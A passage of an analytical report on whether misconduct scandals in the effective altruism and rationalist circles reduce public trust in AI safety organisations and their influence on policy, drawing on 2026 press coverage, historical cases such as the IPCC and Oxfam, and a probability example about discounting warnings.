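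Admitting an error may do more for trust in the scientist than for trust in the field. *Common*, a University of Houston summary by Fickman, describes experiments in which people read about a scientist whose finding another team could not reproduce. They trusted the scientist more if he admitted that he had been wrong. Fickman writes that admissions also increase trust in science, but people who read the admission did not report significantly more trust in science than those who read his refusal to admit it. The evidence for a wider benefit is a correlation between trust in the scientist and trust in science.

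Experiments on news corrections are less hopeful. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) reports that people trusted a news outlet less after reading a correction, whether the outlet or somebody else had posted it, but were better informed when the outlet corrected itself. As the political scientist Brendan Nyhan put it, "you're going to take the hit anyway". Corrections may work differently from harassment cases because many readers had not known about the error. An organisation that announces a case nobody would have discovered may likewise lose trust it would otherwise have kept, but disclosure is still better for the people whom a hidden case puts at risk.

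### What opinion polls can detect

None of these studies measured trust in AI safety. A national poll is an obvious way to try, but it runs into two difficulties.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, was later convicted of fraud. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and TIME published the women's accounts of harassment in February 2023. Because these events happened close together, a poll showing that opinion of effective altruism worsened between early 2022 and late 2023 could not separate the effect of harassment from that of a multibillion-dollar fraud or new attitudes to AI.

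The other difficulty is that a poll may include very few people who know the movement. If 3% of adults know effective altruism well enough to have an opinion of it, a poll of 2,000 adults would include about 60 of them, and the margin of error for their answers would be about 13 percentage points either way. The margin for the change between two such polls would be about 18 points, so the pollster could not rule out chance if favourable opinion fell from 50% to 35%. To reduce the margin in a single poll to 3 points, the pollster would need to question more than 35,000 people.

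Polls about AI have plenty of informed respondents, but they don't measure trust in the AI safety community. People can want AI companies to slow down without having heard of any safety organisation, and a scandal at one would give them no reason to change their minds. Concern about AI could therefore rise while the reputation of the people who first raised it gets worse.

Regular surveys of people who deal with the field, such as technology journalists and machine learning researchers, would detect changes more easily. An experiment would better identify causes. Researchers could show all participants the same warning from an AI safety group, tell half of them about a harassment case there, and ask how far they believed the warning. They could also vary how the group had responded to the case, as in the experiments with the invented company. The answers would show whether misconduct affects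 belief in a field's claims, which ratings of an employer cannot show.

### The coverage of autumn 2026

News coverage in autumn 2026 mixed allegations of misconduct, accounts of poor handling, and descriptions of people's lawful private lives. Readers needed to separate the three before drawing conclusions about AI safety.

The *New York Times* investigation of 21 September examined AGI House, a shared residence in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, and similar homes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Much AI safety work concerns such systems, so a reader could easily mistake the house for part of the field. It is a general residence for people in the AI industry, not a safety organisation.

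Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) retold the account of a woman who reportedly fled AGI House after a resident repeatedly harassed her. Her account and the claims about other houses are allegations. Landymore adds that police had logged 37 incidents at AGI House since 2022, or about eight a year. A logged incident is not proof of an offence, and a large house known for parties could collect entries for noise. The stories also covered how organisers responded to complaints, which is separate from whether the allegations were true. An organiser who told a woman to try mediation could have handled her complaint badly even if an investigator later found insufficient evidence against the man. Readers had good reason to ask who was responsible for safety in these houses, but little reason to think less of AI safety research groups.

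The Washington Free Beacon's report of 16 November, *'Horrifying'* (Sibarium, 2026), dealt more directly with the AI field. It opened with an AI company employee who was listed in a state filing as a manager of the company behind the private parties in the Bay Area. The AI company said it does not comment on individual staff. Sibarium also wrote that people who shape powerful AI systems "often behave in obscene and offensive ways".

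The evidence does not support "often". Tech Times UK notes that the filings do not establish that any of the three AI workers named in them attended a party, and that one is no longer listed as a manager. Three people would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 1,100 who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Sibarium also wrote that the parties attracted a disproportionate number of employees from two AI companies, but conceded that the share of guests who work in AI is hard to know. Attending the parties is lawful, and even an exact figure would not be evidence that anyone mistreats colleagues or mishandles complaints. The woman's allegation of assault at a party is a separate matter and deserves an investigation.

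Two days later, Brown replied in Reason that the Beacon had shown no company pressure on women. She also suggested that the story spread partly because "people love to hate AI and anyone involved with it right now". That fits the climate surveys, in which trust fell mostly among people already inclined to doubt. But Brown was commenting on the Beacon's article and did not investigate the matter herself, so her column leaves open whether individual women felt pressure from people with influence over their careers.

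The Centre for Effective Altruism's case, which became public in February, gives outsiders much firmer evidence than either story.

| Case | Misconduct | Handling of complaints | Lawful private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI House and similar houses | Allegations | Allegation that one organiser played down a complaint | Shared living and parties |
| Private parties in the Bay Area | One woman's allegation of assault | No investigation reported | The parties, and managing the company that runs them |
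| Centre for Effective Altruism | An outside investigator found sexual harassment | The same investigator found that reasonable preventive steps were not taken | Not at issue |

The last row deserves the most weight in deciding how far to trust the institutions around AI safety, although it concerns one employer in a neighbouring movement. Someone who had read only the more lurid stories could think less of the field, but for weaker reasons.

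An organisation also needs to answer each kind of story differently. The considerate response that worked in the experiments suits a complaint of harassment. "No comment" is a reasonable answer when an AI company is asked about an employee's lawful private life, because an apology would treat that life as misconduct. But "no comment" does not help a woman who says that someone assaulted her. Without discussing any individual, the company could publish how to report a colleague's conduct outside work and who would investigate.

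## Effects on policy influence

Governments can keep using an organisation's advice after a scandal, or drop the organisation while most voters pay little attention. Governments depended on both the UN's climate panel and the aid charity Oxfam when misconduct cases became public, but treated the two very differently.

### A climate panel and an aid charity

In February 2015 Rajendra Pachauri resigned as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. A researcher at The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), the New Delhi centre he directed, had accused him of sexual harassment, and police were investigating. He denied the allegations and said someone had hacked his email account (Pidcock, 2015, *Pachauri steps down as head of UN climate Panel*).

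Later proceedings produced a workplace finding against Pachauri but no criminal conviction. In May 2015, TERI's internal complaints committee found that he had misused his position and violated the institute's harassment policy (DNA India, 2015). A criminal court framed charges in 2018 but closed the case after he died in February 2020 (The Week, *Sexual harassment case Delhi tribunal dismisses appeal against ICC's findings*, 2023). In March 2022, a Delhi sessions judge ruled that no stigma attached to his reputation because the prosecution "could not prove" the allegations (Lokmat Times, *Delhi court rules out 'stigma' on RK Pachauri's reputation*, 2022). An industrial tribunal nevertheless confirmed the committee's finding in 2023 (Bar and Bench, *Man should know difference between consent and 'no'*).

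Pachauri's resignation hardly delayed the IPCC's work. On the day he resigned, its bureau appointed a vice-chair, Ismail El Gizouli, as acting chair (IPCC, 2015). Delegates meeting in Nairobi heard the resignation letter and then started on their agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Tuesday, 24 February 2015* (2015). The panel already had rules for replacing a chair who left early, and Pachauri's term was due to end that year anyway.

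Almost 200 governments were then preparing a climate agreement for December, with the IPCC's findings as their main guide, VOA Cambodia reported. They adopted the Paris Agreement on schedule. Hundreds of scientists with no connection to TERI had written the panel's latest assessment, which was finished the year before. Nobody appears to have surveyed negotiators about whether they trusted the panel less, so a small loss of standing could have gone unnoticed.

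Oxfam fared much worse. In February 2018 the British press reported sexual misconduct by Oxfam staff in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The charity had investigated in 2011, dismissed four people and let three others resign, but had told the public little. Within days, Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for UK government money until ministers were satisfied with its safeguards. It had received about £32 million from the government's aid department in 2016–17. Its chief executive told MPs that about 7,000 people had cancelled regular donations since the story broke. The government did not let Oxfam bid again until 2021.

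Ministers were paying Oxfam to send staff to work with vulnerable people, so how it dealt with abusive staff was part of the service they were buying. Climate negotiators wanted the IPCC's assessment, and they could read the research behind it. AI safety organisations do both kinds of work. They publish research that anyone can read, and some also advise officials in private or test models that few outsiders can see. A misconduct case would probably reduce their influence more in the private work.

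### The argument for discounting AI safety's advice

Some critics want governments to treat the field's advice with suspicion because of how its members behave. Set out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Officials cannot check much of what AI safety advisers tell them, so they have to trust the advisers.
2. The community around AI safety handles misconduct badly.
3. People who handle misconduct badly are less likely to give honest and careful advice.
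4. Officials should therefore discount the field's advice.

The need for trust depends on the kind of advice.

| Advice | How an official could check it |
|---|---|
| A published experiment with its code and data | Ask another team to repeat it |
| A test of an unreleased model | Ask the company to admit a second evaluator |
| A forecast | Examine the reasoning and the forecaster's record; the outcome may be years away |
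| A private briefing | Ask someone with no tie to the adviser |
| An employee's account of what colleagues believe | Ask the colleagues |

The most widely read warning of 2026 came from an employee, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of helping to build large models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within hours, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, confirmed that people inside the company hold such beliefs and put the chance of that outcome within ten years above one in ten. These details come from the software engineer Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) and its Chinese translation, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026).

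Officials could therefore check what Coxon said about his colleagues. It is much harder to check whether the colleagues are right, because some of their evidence comes from models the public has not seen. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the insiders' access to those models as a reason to take them seriously. Outsiders lack that access, so they have to take the insiders' word for what the models can do.

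Critics had accused the AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon had an answer in his own case, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but officials can't learn from it whether he was right or how AI safety organisations treat complaints.

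The claim that the community handles misconduct badly is well supported in particular cases. The Centre for Effective Altruism left a complaint uninvestigated for months, and the Center for Applied Rationality admitted serious mistakes. But little is documented about AI safety research organisations. Most safety papers at the leading conferences come from people with no identified tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so a finding against the Centre provides very little evidence about them.

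Critics rarely defend the link between mishandled complaints and bad advice, which is the weakest part of their argument. Berkeley's finding against Geoff Marcy did not cast doubt on any of the planets he discovered. The link is more plausible when a conflict of interest caused the failure. Julia Wise of the Community Health team had to handle a complaint about a friend who sat on the board overseeing her employer. A model evaluator whose friends built the model, or whose funder has invested in the company, has a similar conflict. An official who learns that an organisation's staff cannot investigate their own friends has some reason to ask how they would report on those friends' models.

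### How far a warning should count

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Ana's nonprofit has tested it privately and warns that it is. If the nonprofit is candid, it would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it is not, it would warn about 90% of both, because alarm brings in grants. How much the warning changes the official's estimate should depend on how likely the nonprofit is to be candid.

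| Chance that the nonprofit is candid | Chance that the model is dangerous, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 0% | 20% |

If the official hears that the director ignored Ana's complaint, and lowers the chance that the warning is candid from 80% to 50%, the warning raises the official's estimate by 11 points instead of 26. This drop in candour matches the earlier example of 100 organisations only if every badly run organisation is also dishonest about its research, an assumption that favours the critics.

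Even if the official completely distrusts the warning, their estimate should fall only to the 20% they started with. A warning that people would have given whether or not the danger was real is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A harassment scandal, however serious, therefore doesn't justify concluding that AI poses no risk.

Evidence from other people can restore most of the official's lost confidence. If an outside team repeats the test and confirms the result, the nonprofit's candour no longer matters and the estimate returns to 69%. If a second group gives the same warning, and the official also thinks it only 50% likely to be candid, the estimate rises from 31% to 45%, provided the two groups judged independently. The second warning adds much less when both groups depend on the same funder and their staff share houses.

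The strongest part of Duncan's case concerns conflicts of interest. According to the summary that opens Huxiu's translation, evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no system for handling such conflicts. The summary proposes compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight. It exaggerates in one respect, since Coefficient Giving has a conflict policy for its grantmakers, but the remedies are sound. They would be worth having even if nobody in AI safety had ever harassed anyone, and they would let officials rely on good work from people they don't trust.

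A fair official who trusts a group less because it mishandled misconduct would apply the same standard to every group. AI companies, universities and trade associations lobby on the same questions as AI safety groups, and some of them have mishandled complaints too. Counting only one side's misconduct becomes a way of choosing whom to believe for other reasons.

### The attacks of September and October 2026

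Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026), many more than earlier warnings of the same kind. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, and one by an Anthropic researcher in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million. Coxon wrote that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS). More than 20 members of Congress soon called for action.

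Critics responded within days, and most of their prominent arguments concerned money, ideology and networks. On 15 September the AI researcher Ben Goertzel alleged in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to an ideological network before he joined either company, and that its members had helped to stage his exit. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. Six days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared the field to the people who had policed speech on social media. Its summary covers pressure for regulation, the careers of AI safety experts, the evaluator METR and partisanship, but not harassment or complaints.

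Other critics objected to the policies themselves. The subtitle of Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Judging that claim does not require knowing anything about the private conduct of AI safety researchers.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the investigative site Model Republic, examines who was spreading the attacks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before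 the resignation and rose sharply straight after it.

Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. These included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two advocacy groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But he also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

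Johnston's method can show who posted most often and when, but not how many readers each account persuaded or whether the accounts coordinated. A post with 173 million views would have caused some sudden rise in criticism even without a campaign. He also chose accounts because they attacked AI safety, so his data cannot show whether the field's supporters were less organised. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are working to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Some of the critics have no industry ties, and a field that blamed every attack on paid opponents would miss the criticism it should answer.

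Duncan and a newsletter writer writing as SE Gyges put more emphasis on the community's private life. Duncan's essay of 16 September connects abuse in the rationalist community with its members' current requests for public trust, but mixes that history with the community's beliefs, donors and politics. On 23 October, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) wrote of the field's founding circle that "These people shouldn't make policy". Gyges argued that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for that circle.

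Gyges gives evidence that the circle has been influential, including its part in finding early funding for DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. But Gyges argues mainly from origins and association, which cannot show that a particular recommendation is wrong. Lawful private relationships also give officials no reason to discount advice. The smokescreen claim is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of safety papers by authors outside the dedicated organisations. Gyges also says the same people influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, so a government that refused to hear anyone they had influenced would lose the advice of many of the industry's experts as well as its critics.

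### Hearings, bills and official statements

The White House joined the attacks in September. Johnston records that it reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". At about the same time, President Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". These statements reject an ideology and a prediction, and neither mentions harassment.

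No congressional hearing, bill or official statement in 2026 appears to have cited misconduct, or the mishandling of a complaint, as a reason to disregard advice from the AI safety field. Congress could have used its February law on harassment at NIH-funded institutions as a model for similar conditions on AI safety work. The Free Beacon's report on private parties appeared only in mid-November, which left little time to use it in a hearing.

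If a misconduct scandal reduced policy influence, the public record would miss much of the effect. A legislator's aide who reads about a scandal can stop inviting an organisation's staff to briefings without giving a reason. Lists of witnesses and meetings might reveal a pattern, but the numbers are small. Suppose a committee hears 40 witnesses a year, of whom eight usually come from AI safety groups. Even if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce four or fewer such witnesses in about one year in 13. Researchers would need data from several committees or several years to tell a real decline from luck. Interviews with former staff might be quicker, if they could speak without being quoted by name.

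### Signs of influence in the same autumn

Officials paid more attention to AI risk that autumn. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI gained more prominence in voters' minds in one week than in the previous year. He adds that many lawmakers began to call for regulation and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed ways of "pacing" the most advanced development. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had supported the same idea in July. Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* report that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September and that six AI companies reached an accord with the White House in October.

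The November elections also went well for supporters of regulation. Tomorrow Together, a political committee that backs candidates who favour AI and data centre rules, won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely and that voters had passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres.

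These events are poor evidence of the AI safety community's own standing. Hashim thought AI had not decided most people's votes. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more of them named concerns such as corruption and the cost of living. People who oppose a data centre near their town may care mainly about electricity bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for an AI safety organisation, and Hashim for Transformer, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, so all three had reasons to look for good news, although they were cautious about what had caused the results. Still, candidates who favour regulation won despite attacks on AI safety.

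If the field's proposals fail in 2027, misconduct will be only one possible explanation, and others will be simpler. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president keeps his veto over federal legislation. Even with the 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

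Industry money is another explanation. In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to act on voters' widespread mistrust of AI companies. Two months later, Philip Dowdell published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in Model Republic. He followed tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers, who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. He found at least two dozen such campaigns about AI, and only three of the articles urged caution. The marketing firm that appears to have run the campaigns declined to comment.

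Foundations also pay for much of AI safety's work. Either side's spending can explain a vote in Congress without reference to how a nonprofit in Berkeley or Oxford treated its staff, though it is not evidence of whose arguments are correct.

Researchers could separate the effect of misconduct from these other causes by comparing organisations. Vetoes and industry lobbying affect all AI safety groups, so if only the groups with a public misconduct case lost meetings, contracts or seats on advisory bodies, misconduct would be the more likely cause. Few cases in AI safety suit this comparison. The organisation with the clearest recent finding against it, the Centre for Effective Altruism, is best known for running conferences and an online forum, so it probably had little access to officials to lose.
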